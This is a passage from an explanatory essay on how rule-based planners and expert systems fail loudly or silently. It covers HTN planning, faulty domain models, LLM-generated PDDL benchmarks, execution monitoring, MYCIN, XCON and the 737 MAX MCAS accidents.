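For example, if the planner ignores roads, every plan for a truck delivery to the island includes the truck arriving there. Once roads are back in the model, no truck can reach the island, which explains why the delivery is impossible.

Sreedharan and colleagues showed online participants a dialogue about moving a package. In 75.4% of the 60 valid responses, participants preferred an explanation that included the unreachable landmark to one that only showed how a sample plan fails. The survey didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone fix a faulty domain model.

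Later systems answer narrower questions. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) answers "why is the task unsolvable?" with sets of conflicting goals, and "how can I make it solvable?" with sets of goals to give up. These answers would help a dispatcher with too many deliveries for one day, but not one with a single parcel that no method covers.

Finding a missing action requires knowledge from outside the planner's model. The system in *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) asks a language model, which in one case found that a kitchen domain had no action for starting the microwave. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) instead repairs a domain using examples of plans that should work and plans that shouldn't. Explaining why a planning problem is unsolvable is still "largely open and understudied",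 according to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026).

### Why the signal may never come

Suppose the depot adds a method for customers who aren't at home: wait ten minutes, then deliver the parcel. The domain model doesn't represent people coming home, so waiting changes none of the facts. After simulating the wait, the planner has the same task in the same state, so it keeps applying the method and never reaches the line that returns failure.

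Alford and colleagues report that SHOP2 doesn't check whether it has already encountered the same problem, and they describe a simple test that would stop this loop. But the test would miss the loop if the method also included a task to record the delay after the delivery. Each round would then add another entry to the list of remaining tasks, so the planner would never encounter exactly the same problem twice.

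Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, proved that no algorithm can decide for every HTN problem whether a plan exists, even though the world in these problems has a finite number of states. In classical planning, where the aim is just to reach a goal state, a finite number of states guarantees an answer. A plan never needs to visit the same state twice, so the planner has only finitely many plans to examine. An HTN task may require passing through the same state many times, which removes the limit on a plan's length.

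The proof uses grammars, which are sets of rules that generate strings of letters. Computer scientists already knew that no algorithm can always tell whether two grammars of a certain type have a string in common. Erol and colleagues translated each grammar into methods and made their actions alternate, so that an action from the first grammar writes a letter and the next action, from the second grammar, must use up the same letter. A plan exists exactly when the two grammars have a string in common, so a planner that always gave the right answer would solve a problem that no algorithm can solve.

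A systematic search will eventually find a plan if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. Every sound and complete HTN planner has some problems on which this happens. An HTN planner therefore can't always report that there is no plan, which is the loud failure people expect from an authored agent.

Banning recursion, so that no task can reappear among its own subtasks, can guarantee that the planner eventually reaches an answer. So can putting all tasks in a fixed order. But the answer may still take too long. Alford, Bercher and Aha (2015) showed in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning* that for problems with a fixed task order, variables and unrestricted recursion, the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

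In practice, people limit the search. The planner that Magnaguagno and colleagues describe backtracks when it runs out of memory for nested tasks, and it returns the same "failure" value as when no method applies. They tested it on 40 problems in which trucks of limited capacity deliver packages, with a limit of 60 seconds each. The basic version solved none of them. Adding loop detection raised the number to 15, and adding two other improvements as well raised it to 40, so every problem the basic version failed to solve had a plan.

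A timeout does not show whether a plan exists. An exhausted search is stronger evidence that none exists, provided the planner is complete for the domain. Friedman, Goldman and colleagues (2020), in *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context*, warn that some of SHOP3's more expressive features can compromise completeness. For classical planning problems, some planners can also produce a *certificate of unsolvability*, a proof that no plan exists, which a separate program can check. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) calls such certificates "not very satisfying as explanations".

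Even a certificate rules out only one of the five causes, a search cut off too early. It assumes the domain model and the facts are correct, so a planner could correctly prove from them that the island parcel has no plan even though the plane is ready. Still, a planner should return different values for "no plan exists" and "no plan found in time", because a dispatcher would respond to them differently.

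### BDI agents, Soar and behaviour trees

When SHOP2 backtracks, it undoes only simulated steps. But a BDI agent chooses its plans while it acts, so it may have driven a parcel to the harbour before it finds that it has no plan for crossing the water. The details can get lost as the agent passes the failure up to the higher-level goal. Unless the platform keeps a record of the subgoals, a person may learn only that the delivery failed.

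When Soar gets stuck, it records the type of impasse, which is more informative than SHOP2's single value. Soar also creates a *substate*, a separate workspace where other rules can try to resolve the impasse. If none of them apply, another impasse arises within the substate. For the island parcel, the record would show that Soar had no operator to select, but not whether the authors forgot a rule or whether a fact that would have triggered one was missing.

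Behaviour trees, which are common in games and robotics, arrange conditions and actions in a tree. The controller runs the tree many times a second, and each node returns success, failure or "running". A *fallback* node tries its branches in order and returns failure only if all of them fail. At the depot, the truck branch would fail, and since there is no branch for the plane, the failure would travel up to the root. Many controllers then run the tree again, so the same failure may recur all morning unnoticed. A node can also return "running" indefinitely, for example if it is waiting for a truck that has broken down.

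### Catch-all methods

All these signals appear only when the agent runs out of options, so a default option can prevent them, as the post-office clause did for the houseboat. Authors have good reason to include a default, because most customers would rather collect a parcel from the post office than have it stay at the depot.

In SHOP2, the effect of the default depends on how the author writes it. If it is again the final clause of the truck method, SHOP2 never uses it for the island parcel, because a truck is free and an earlier clause applies. The planner therefore still returns failure.

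Suppose the author writes the default as a separate method that always applies. After failing with both trucks, the planner backtracks to this method and returns a plan to take the parcel to the post office. It would return the same plan if the air method existed but had the wrong weight limit, or if the database listed the plane as away. In a planner that treats a memory limit as an ordinary failure, the default can replace a proper delivery plan that the search would have found with more memory. The dispatcher sees a valid plan in every case, so has no reason to investigate.

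A default method with no subtasks is worse. SHOP2 allows such methods, and when it uses one, it removes the task from the list. If the parcel was the only delivery, no tasks are left, and the planner returns an empty plan as a success while the parcel is still on the shelf.

The other agents have equivalents. A BDI programmer can write a plan whose conditions always hold, and a Soar programmer can add a rule that proposes waiting when there is nothing else to do. In a behaviour tree, the last branch of a fallback can be an action that always succeeds, which makes the fallback succeed too.

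A default can also report the failure if one of its steps sends the dispatcher a message with the task and the precondition that failed. The planner still returns a plan, and the dispatcher learns that the usual methods didn't apply. If nobody has time to read every message, the depot can count how often the agent uses the default. A sudden rise would suggest that a method is missing or that the database contains an error.

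## How can a valid plan be wrong?

A plan is *valid* if, according to the planner's domain model, its actions lead from the stated starting facts to the goal, even if that model is wrong. A planner with a faulty model can therefore return a valid plan that fails when carried out, and it reports no problem because the plan follows the model's rules.

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, give the usual definition for classical planning. A state *s* is the set of facts that currently hold. An action *a* has preconditions, pre(*a*), facts that it makes true, add(*a*), and facts that it makes false, del(*a*). It can run if *s* contains all of pre(*a*), and the state afterwards is

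γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

A plan is valid if every action can run when its turn comes and the final state contains every fact in the goal. In HTN planning, the actions must also result from breaking down the given tasks with the available methods.

The plan that sends a fully loaded truck across a weak bridge is valid in the depot's model. Driving requires only that the truck is on the near side and that a road leads to the far side. Both facts hold, so the action can run. The action replaces the fact that the truck is on the near side with the fact that it is on the far side, and the plan continues. The calculation does not include the strength of the bridge.

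### Errors that lose plans and errors that add them

Some errors in a model make a task look harder than it is. The planner then overlooks plans that would work and may end up with none. Other errors make the task look easier, so the planner accepts plans that won't work.

| Error in the model | At the depot | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing method | Nobody wrote the method for air transport. | No plan |
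| Extra precondition | Every delivery requires a signature, even to a parcel locker. | No plan |
| Missing intended effect | Loading a parcel doesn't add the fact that it is on the truck. | No plan |
| Missing precondition | Driving across a bridge has no weight limit. | Valid plan that fails |
| Omitted side effect | Storing a parcel doesn't make the locker compartment occupied. | Valid plan that fails |
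| Wrong starting fact | The database lists truck 2 as free, but it is in the workshop. | Valid plan that fails |

Part of this pattern can be proved if all preconditions and goals are positive statements. When an action's description leaves out a precondition or a fact that the action deletes, every plan that was valid before stays valid, and any newly valid plan depends on the mistake.

A locker can't sign, so under the signature rule the planner finds no plan for the first locker delivery, and the dispatcher has a reason to check the rules that morning.

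The side effect is harder to notice. Suppose parcels A and B are on a truck at the lockers, and compartment 7 is free. Storing a parcel requires the parcel to be on the truck and the compartment to be free. The action should delete both facts, but its author forgot the second one. The planner's simulation then runs as follows:

1. At the start, A and B are on the truck and compartment 7 is free.
2. After the agent stores A, A is in compartment 7, B is on the truck, and compartment 7 is still free.
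3. After the agent stores B, both parcels are in compartment 7.

The goal was to have both parcels in the lockers, so the plan is valid. At the real lockers, the second parcel doesn't fit. With the correct side effect, step 3 would have been impossible, and the planner would have looked for another compartment or reported failure.

A wrong starting fact can stay harmless for a while. If the planner always tries truck 1 first, the entry for truck 2 makes no difference until truck 1 is busy. The planner then assigns the delivery to a truck that has no wheels on. (A faulty sensor can feed the planner false facts in the same way.)

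The table gives only the usual results. An error that removes one plan can go unnoticed if another remains. If the depot has a method for sending parcels by ferry, the planner uses it for the island parcel, and nobody learns that the plane would have been faster. An overly permissive model may do no harm for years if all the heavy parcels happen to go to the depot's side of the river.

### Facts that nobody entered

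Most planners use the *closed-world assumption*, which treats any fact missing from the starting state as false. This is why the planner treated the island as having no airfield when nobody had entered one. Without that fact, it could not find a plan and reported failure.

The same assumption has the opposite effect when a precondition requires something *not* to be the case, because a missing fact can then add a plan. Suppose driving requires that the road is not closed. The council closes a road for repairs and nobody tells the depot. "The road is closed" isn't in the database, so the planner treats it as false and sends the truck.

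An author can often choose whether a plan fails loudly or silently. The precondition could be "someone confirmed this morning that the road is open" instead of "the road is not closed". A missing entry then blocks the plan instead of permitting it. But someone has to confirm every road every morning, and a forgotten entry leaves trucks idle.

Zuo and colleagues point out that goals, by contrast, follow an *open-world* assumption, so any fact the goal doesn't mention may end up true or false. Leaving a requirement out of the goal therefore usually causes a silent failure. For example, if the goal is only that the parcel is in the locker, a plan that leaves the truck parked beside the lockers overnight is valid.

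### Conditions checked too early

A planner can accept a bad plan even when every statement in its model is true, if it checks a condition at the wrong moment. In the loading-bay example from Oates, HDDL turns the requirement that the bay be open into a separate checking step, which must come before the rest of the shipping method, though other steps can come in between. A planner may therefore check that the bay is open, close it, load the order, dispatch it and reopen the bay.

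HDDL accepts 5! / (2! × 2!) = 30 sequences of three shipping actions, two of them in a fixed order, and two maintenance actions, also in a fixed order. SHOP2's stricter interpretation allows 19 of them.

Even the stricter reading covers only the first action. In 12 of the 19 sequences, no part of the shipment happens while the bay is closed. In the other 7, the shipment starts with the bay open and continues after maintenance closes it. To exclude these 7 as well, the author has to make the open bay a precondition of every shipping action, not just of the method.

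HDDL's designers chose the weaker reading because they saw no easy way to translate the stricter one into ordinary HTN planning without method preconditions. Oates has found a translation. It adds two facts that act as a lock, preventing unrelated actions from coming between a method's check and its first action, and most of the argument has a machine-checked proof. Until planners adopt it, the same file can permit different plans in different planners. A team that tests its methods on SHOP3 and then switches to a planner that follows the HDDL standard may get plans that its tests could never have produced. If all tasks have a fixed order, both readings permit the same plans.

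### When language models write the model

Writing a domain model takes expertise, so researchers have tried having language models do it, usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). PDDL describes a planning task in two files. The *domain file* contains the actions with their preconditions and effects, and the *problem file* contains the objects, starting facts and goal of one task.

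Zuo and colleagues tested how well language models write problem files. Their benchmark, Planetarium, pairs 145,918 planning problems with English descriptions. The model receives a description and a correct domain file. The benchmark converts the model's problem file and a reference file into graphs of objects and facts, and adds every fact that must be true once the goal is reached. It then checks whether the two graphs match after renaming objects, so that different ways of writing the same problem are accepted.

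In 2024, a planner could solve 94.4% of the problem files that GPT-4o wrote, but only 24.8% were correct. Some of the gap arose because the models often declared types for their objects although the domain file didn't use types. Scores rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored these declarations. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on about 13,000 Planetarium examples, and the best model got about 32% right. GPT-4o mini wrote the most readable files but was among the worst at writing correct ones.

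These figures are out of date. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 300 Planetarium problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 79.7% right, Gemma 4 31B 61.2%, Claude Haiku 4.5 58.0% and Qwen3-Coder 30B 15.2%. Sonnet's score was close to the highest possible, because 58 of the 300 descriptions contradicted their reference files and it solved 239 of the other 242.

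The 58 contradictions came from two undocumented defects in how the benchmark had produced its English text. The defects affected half of the 6,172 problems in one of its three domains, and all of the affected problems looked usable.

Planetarium covers three textbook domains, and people write the actions. *TEXT2WORLD* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to write the actions too, in 101 domains. The descriptions explained in general terms what each action was for, and the models had to work out the preconditions and effects. After up to three rounds of syntax corrections, 89.1% of the domain files from the best model, DeepSeek-R1, were usable. But it scored only 65.0 out of 100 for preconditions and 67.3 for effects, on a measure that penalises both missing and superfluous entries.

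Hu and colleagues also checked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors by hand and found that most came from leaving out essential preconditions or effects. The truck is sent over the bridge because a precondition is missing.

Another mistake is to use two names for one fact. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) gives the example of a model that describes a tile as "clear" in one place and "free" in another. At the depot, suppose that storing a parcel requires the compartment to be "free" but deletes the fact that it is "empty". The compartment then stays "free" after a parcel is stored, and the planner will again put two parcels in it. If another action had the names the other way round, the planner could instead find no plan.

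### Asking a language model to find the errors

One might hope that a language model could at least recognise a faulty model. Hu and colleagues tested this on domain files written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human annotators and a language model independently looked for errors in the actions. Cohen's κ, which measures how far two raters agree beyond chance, was 0.10. The formula is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

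where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance. If chance alone would give 50% agreement, for example, a κ of 0.10 means that they agreed on 55%.

The test is from early 2025, but later results are consistent with it. Vaccarino and colleagues had newer models review their own files and rewrite them where they saw a fault. Across five benchmarks in planning, logic and constraint solving, the models broke 1,006 of the 8,559 files that had been correct (11.8%), more than they repaired. Sonnet 4.6's score on Planetarium fell from 79.7% to 70.3%. When reviewing, a model has only the file and the same description it had when it made the mistake.

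Vaccarino and colleagues call the files that run without an error message the "silent region". In another test, they let the models revise a file only when the planner reported an error. This barely changed the planning scores, because nearly all the wrong files already ran without an error message.

Their own system replaces the reviewer with fixed checks. For example, it compares the number of objects in the description with the number in the file, and tests whether the goal would be unreachable even if no action deleted a fact. A language model then rewrites the file, and the system keeps the new version only if the checks find fewer faults in it. This process broke 1.3% of correct files across all the benchmarks and raised the four models' Planetarium scores by 0.6 to 8.2 points. The checks can't detect a missing condition, since a file without it may still pass all of them.

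Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, combined several kinds of check. They accepted a problem file only if all of the following were true:

- A parser could read it.
- It used the domain's vocabulary correctly.
- A planner found a plan.
- A separate program confirmed that the plan was valid.
- A language model judged that the file matched the description.

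GPT-4.1 mini wrote the files and could revise them twice. On Planetarium, with one worked example in the prompt, 58.3% of its files passed every check, but only 41.7% were equivalent to the reference. On problems involving time or quantities such as fuel, 73.3% passed and 6.7% matched the reference. The comparison for these problems was stricter about how a file expresses the problem, so many of the mismatches may be harmless. Runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern.

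Rosa and colleagues also read 24 of the files themselves. The language model had accepted 12 of these, but 3 of them misrepresented the task. It had rejected the other 12, but 8 of them were faithful. The sample is too small to give reliable error rates, but it shows that a file could be wrong even when the model had accepted it.

### Checking against something outside the model

VAL, a standard plan validator, confirmed the plans. It works through a plan action by action and checks that the plan fits the given domain and problem files. This catches the planner's mistakes and is very useful when a language model has written the plan. But if VAL gets the same faulty files as the planner, it will approve the trip across the bridge, just as two identical computers running the same faulty program will agree on a wrong answer.

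A validator can find errors in a model if it has a better model to compare it with. SHOP's incorrect solutions at the 2000 competition followed from its own domain descriptions and were wrong only when checked against the organisers' descriptions. Outside competitions and benchmarks, a correct model is rarely available, and if the depot had one, the planner would be using it.

Plans that have worked in the past are easier to get. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) describes a system that uses VAL to check known good plans against a newly written domain file. If an action's preconditions don't hold, the action may have a wrong precondition, or an earlier action may lack an effect. The system passes the error message to a language model, which rewrites the domain file, and repeats this until all the plans are valid or time runs out.

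Such a test finds models that are too strict. A model that is only too permissive passes, because it accepts every plan that works along with others that don't. For example, all the successful deliveries in the depot's records remain valid in a model without weight limits.

People can supply knowledge that isn't in any file. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote preconditions and effects for 41 actions. A validator caught basic syntax errors, but people had to catch factual ones, such as missing effects. GPT-4 translated the model into English for readers who didn't know PDDL and turned their comments into corrections. A planner then used the corrected models to help solve 48 tasks. Correcting the model once saves people from inspecting every plan. However, while readers can check each condition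 on the page, they will notice that the weight limit is missing only if they think of it themselves.

Another option is to test the plans in a simulator. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes a benchmark that runs each plan in a simulated environment with its own rules, and notes that Text2World doesn't verify whether plans can be applied. A simulator checks the domain file independently, but somebody has to write its rules too, and that person may also leave out the bridge.

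### Planning with known doubts

Sometimes the author suspects where the model may be wrong. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) lets the author mark preconditions and effects as possible. In the paper's example, a robot's gripper may have a fault that would let it pick up only light balls, so the author marks "the ball is light" as a possible precondition.

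A gripper with this fault will fail every time it tries to lift a heavy ball, so a good plan has to include something other than a second attempt. Trying again would help if the gripper slipped at random.

With *K* marked items, each of which may or may not be real, there are 2^*K* complete models. The *robustness* of a plan π is the total probability of the models in which it succeeds:

*R*(π) = Σ Pr(*D*ᵢ), over all models *D*ᵢ in which π reaches the goal

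Nguyen and colleagues work through an abstract case with three doubts and a plan of two actions. At the depot, it could look like this. The agent has to let a customer know about a parcel, and its plan is to send a text message and then leave a card at the door. The author has three doubts:

- Texting may require a registered phone number, which the depot doesn't have.
- The customer may or may not notice the card.
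- Leaving the card may use up the last one.

That makes 2³ = 8 models. In the four where texting needs no registered number, the message gets through. In the other four, the message fails and everything depends on the card, which works in two of them. Whether it was the last card makes no difference. The plan succeeds in 6 of the 8 models, so if they are equally likely, its robustness is 3/4. If the author thinks there is a 90% chance that texting requires a registered number, the robustness falls to

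0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

The calculation assumes the agent carries on to the card when the text fails. Under the usual rule, one impossible action makes the whole plan fail, so only the four models in which the text works would count. With equal probabilities, the robustness would then be 1/2.

A planner can look for a plan above a chosen level of robustness, and Nguyen and colleagues show how to translate this problem into a form that existing probabilistic planners accept. However, *K* doubts give 2^*K* possible models, so 20 doubts give more than a million. A more serious limitation is that the method assumes the true model is one of these. An author who never thought of the weight limit won't mark it as possible, and the plan across the bridge may then get a robustness of 1.

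### Repairing the model from test plans

Once someone knows that a plan fails, they can use it to correct the model. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* compares ways to do this. Each problem comes with positive test plans, which must reach the goal, and negative ones, which must fail at a particular step. The negative plans, which the record of successful deliveries lacked, can show that a model is too permissive.

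Researchers made the faulty models by randomly adding or removing preconditions and effects in 12 competition domains. A conventional algorithm looked for the smallest set of changes that would satisfy every test. Its changes always passed the tests, but they often weren't the right ones. It scored 0.49 on F₁, which combines the share of proposed changes that were correct with the share of correct changes that it proposed.

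Suppose the only negative test is the loaded truck on the weak bridge, and no positive test includes a loaded truck on a bridge. A model repaired by banning loaded trucks from all bridges would pass every test, but it would also rule out many deliveries that the depot could make.

Language models did better at guessing the intended rule, partly because they could use the names of actions and facts as clues. The best, GLM 5.2, reached an F₁ of 0.87 from the faulty domain file alone. But its repairs satisfied only 82% of the tests on average, and just 6% in one domain. When the models could also see the test plans, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best average, 92%. It would make sense to have a language model propose changes and a conventional program reject any that fail a test. Even then, the result would be only as good as the tests, and someone has to discover a failure before writing a test for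 it.

### Watching the plan run

*Execution monitoring* can discover such failures. After each action, the agent compares the state it observes with the state its model predicted. In *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025) call a mismatch an *anomaly*. Writing *s*₀ for the starting state and *s*₍c₎ for the observed one, there is an anomaly after actions *a*₁ to *a*₍c₎ if

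*s*₍c₎ ≠ γ(*s*₀, *a*₁, …, *a*₍c₎)

Not every anomaly matters. If the agent finds compartment 7 full but the plan doesn't need that compartment, the plan can go ahead. A *predicted failure* is an anomaly that will make a later step impossible.

How early the mismatch appears depends on the error. With the forgotten side effect, the model predicts that compartment 7 will still be free after the agent stores parcel A. A sensor in the locker reports that it is occupied, so the agent can choose another compartment before it tries to store parcel B. The truck in the workshop fails to start while the parcel is still at the depot. With the bridge, the failure is loud but late, because the agent may observe no difference until the truck is in the river.

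After predicting a failure, the agent can repair the rest of the plan. Zaidins and colleagues compared three repair algorithms. SHOPFixer tracks which facts each later step relies on, so it can quickly find and replace the endangered part of the plan. IPyHOPPER replans the failed task and then simulates the remaining steps to see whether another one fails. Rewrite gives the planner a new problem whose solution must begin with exactly the actions the agent has already taken.

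The tests covered three domains, with one random disturbance per run and a limit of 300 seconds. In the Rovers domain, where vehicles explore a planet, SHOPFixer failed to repair 35 cases, IPyHOPPER 97 and Rewrite 99. IPyHOPPER ran out of time in 78 of its failures, so most of them don't show that a repair was impossible. Rewrite ran out of time in only 2 of its failures, and in the rest it proved that no plan met Rewrite's requirements.

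Those requirements can be too strict. In one problem, a satellite's instrument lost its calibration just after the satellite had calibrated it. The methods in that domain always put an observation between two calibrations, so no permitted plan calibrates twice in a row. Rewrite therefore reported that there was no repair. The other two algorithms treated the preparation as a failed task and repeated it.

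The disturbances in these tests were changes in the world, such as lost data or a blocked view, and the models were correct. The success rates therefore don't show how well repair works when the model is wrong. A planner with a faulty model uses that same model to repair the plan. If one truck breaks down on the way to the bridge, the planner may well send another fully loaded truck by the same route.

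Monitoring also covers only facts that the model contains and the agent can observe. If the model doesn't represent whether a parcel is intact, it produces no prediction about the parcel's condition for the agent to check, and the agent counts the delivery of a broken vase as a success.

Repair can make an error harder to find. If the agent moves parcel B to another compartment every time, the deliveries succeed and the side effect stays missing from the model. Bainbridge described how automatic control can camouflage failures in the same way. The depot can avoid this by logging every anomaly, including those the agent repaired. If the log shows that compartments are always occupied after a delivery that should have left them free, someone can correct the action and add the failed plan to the negative tests.

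## Did rule-based systems in use know their limits?

An authored agent fails loudly only if its procedures stop applying at about the point where it stops doing the task properly. People have used rule-based programs in medicine, manufacturing and aviation for decades, and some met this condition while others did not.

### MYCIN and the cholera patient

An *expert system* is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built one called MYCIN to advise physicians on antibiotics for meningitis and bacterial blood infections. *Major Lessons from This Work*, by MYCIN's developers, describes a test in which outside experts rated the treatments that MYCIN and Stanford doctors and students had chosen for the same difficult cases. The experts disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with Stanford's own specialists.

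McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, describes a case outside MYCIN's speciality. When told that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy writes that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before that. Cholera causes severe diarrhoea, and replacing the lost fluid is more urgent than killing the bacteria.

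MYCIN gave this advice because of how its rules work. Each rule has a pattern and an action, and MYCIN carries out the action if the pattern matches the facts in its database. Here the facts were a bacterium that it recognised and a site of infection, which was enough to select a drug. MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death, so its rules could not include a condition such as "the patient will live long enough for the drug to work".

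McCarthy expected a physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and to look elsewhere for how to treat it. He thought MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user had common sense and understood its limits. MYCIN's developers also assumed a cooperative and knowledgeable user.

MYCIN could signal some gaps in its knowledge. It had a fixed list of 120 organisms and replied "unrecognized response" when a user entered a name that wasn't on it, such as that of the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, which scientists identified only after the program was finished. But MYCIN checked only the name, so it accepted a listed organism even when its rules didn't cover how to treat the patient.

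MYCIN's checks on other facts were just as uneven. It had a rule that a male patient wasn't pregnant, so it didn't ask pointless questions. But it had no rule connecting the patient's sex with the source of a sample, and when McCarthy deliberately entered amniotic fluid as the source for a male patient, MYCIN accepted it.

MYCIN also attached a number to each conclusion, the *certainty factor*, which might look like a way to signal doubt. For evidence *e* in favour of a hypothesis *h*, it roughly approximates

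(*P*(*h* | *e*) − *P*(*h*)) / (1 − *P*(*h*))

This factor is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If a test result raises the probability of an infection from 20% to 60%, the factor is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. A low value shows that the evidence for a listed organism is weak. But the factor is based only on the listed hypotheses and the evidence the rules mention, so it can be high when the rules leave out something important. UT Austin's course notes *Interaction with Expert* describe a diagnosis program that gave lung cancer a score of 0.81 in a 17-year-old with a persistent fever. The patient had endocarditis, an infection of the heart. An expert agreed that the symptoms fitted lung cancer but would never have expected it in someone so young, and none of the rules took age into account.

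### A sharp drop in performance is not a signal

Researchers in the 1980s called rule-based systems *brittle*. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) uses the word for failure on problems that the builders didn't foresee. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) describes expert systems as working on a "high plateau" of competence until they reach the edge of their knowledge, where they "fall off precipitously". Its hypothetical example is a skin disease program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots.

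People reach the limits of their knowledge too, but Lenat and Feigenbaum argue that people's performance declines more gradually because they can fall back on layers of more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar circuit can use general electronics, then experience with other products from the same company, and finally try switching it off and on. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed giving programs similar breadth, and Lenat's CYC project set out to build a large store of everyday facts for this purpose.

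McCarthy's definition of brittleness includes two faults: expert systems are hard to extend beyond their original scope, and they "usually don't recognize their own limitations". The second fault doesn't follow from a sharp drop in performance, because a program can be useless outside its speciality and still refuse every case from outside it, as MYCIN did with new bacteria. The skin program is also useless outside its speciality, but it returns a diagnosis in the usual form because the spots match a rule.

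More knowledge would probably reduce the number of absurd answers. A program that represented cars as machines could rule out measles. But broader knowledge also has limits, and the program would still need some way to detect when a question fell outside them.

MYCIN is limited evidence about systems in use, since its developers never tested it on hospital wards and stopped work on its medical knowledge in 1978. McCarthy asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors. Some said yes, if someone kept it up to date, but others thought it was nowhere near usable because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its limits.

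### How one company found the gaps in its rules

The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used R1, later called XCON, every day to check customers' orders and work out how the parts of each computer fitted together. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that it configured more than 97% of orders for the company's VAX-11 computers, faster and more accurately than before.

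The first prototype had about 750 rules and made so many mistakes that the company almost cancelled the project three times. A group collected problem reports and sorted them by cause, such as a wrong component description, a wrong rule or a missing rule. The program eventually grew to about 3,500 rules. Just under 40% of the additions were major refinements to what it already covered, and another 10% were minor refinements. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and the rest extended the task, for example to laying out cables.

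People found many of XCON's limits by checking its results and reporting errors. This worked because a faulty configuration eventually became obvious to whoever assembled the computer, and the company had staff to correct the rules. Bobrow and colleagues note that expert systems of this kind often don't specify the limits of their knowledge.

Xerox's Pride, by contrast, was designed to ask for help. It helped engineers design the mechanisms that move paper through a copier. Its knowledge included explicit constraints, such as a minimum width for one roller relative to another, and advice on what to change if a design broke a constraint. If none of the suggested changes gave an acceptable design, Pride asked the engineer for guidance. In one test on an engineer's design, it found flaws, helped locate their source and proposed a design without them.

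This is a useful loud failure from an authored system. Pride's developers had written down the constraints an acceptable result must meet, as well as how to produce one, so the program could detect that its own advice had failed. It could still miss a flaw that no constraint covered. The developers assumed that some design knowledge would always be missing, so they built Pride as an assistant.

In *Expert Systems*, a paper on possible uses in space, Buchanan points out that a program can rely on its user for common sense if it consults them. Buchanan adds that people whose lives depend on such programs need to know the scope and limits of each one, or have tools to find out. Control software often acts without consulting anyone who could supply that common sense.

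### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. At a high *angle of attack* (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air), the engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. It tilts the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, which makes the column feel heavier when the pilot pulls back.

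The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by US accident investigators, lists the original conditions for activation:

- The autopilot is off.
- The flaps are fully retracted.
- The angle of attack, as measured by one sensor, is above a threshold that depends on speed.

The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but MCAS didn't compare their readings. The last condition therefore depended on a sensor reading, even though the function was meant to respond to the actual angle of the wing.

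On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement left sensor that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly. It read about 20° higher than the right one throughout the flight. Events then ran as follows:

1. As the nose lifted for take-off, the captain's *stick shaker*, which warns of an approaching stall, began to vibrate the control column.
2. The pilots retracted the flaps while flying manually. All three conditions now held, and MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds.
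3. The pilots used switches on the control wheel to bring the nose back up. Releasing the switches reset MCAS.
4. Five seconds later the reading was still high, so MCAS pushed the nose down again.
5. The pilots extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which took away one of the conditions, and then retracted them.
6. MCAS activated more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The pilots countered each activation, but not fully in the last few cases, and the aircraft crashed into the sea.

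All 189 people on board died. According to a review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), the repetition was dangerous because each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount regardless of its current position, so commands that the pilots didn't fully reverse added up. One command could move it by up to 2.5° at 0.27° per second. The full movement took about nine seconds, close to the 10 seconds on the flight recorder.

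On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5°, while the right sensor read about 15°. An airliner can't climb away from a runway at 74.5°, but MCAS activated once the flaps were retracted because its angle condition required only a reading above the threshold. The pilots appear to have cut electric power to the stabiliser and later restored it. After a final MCAS activation, the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

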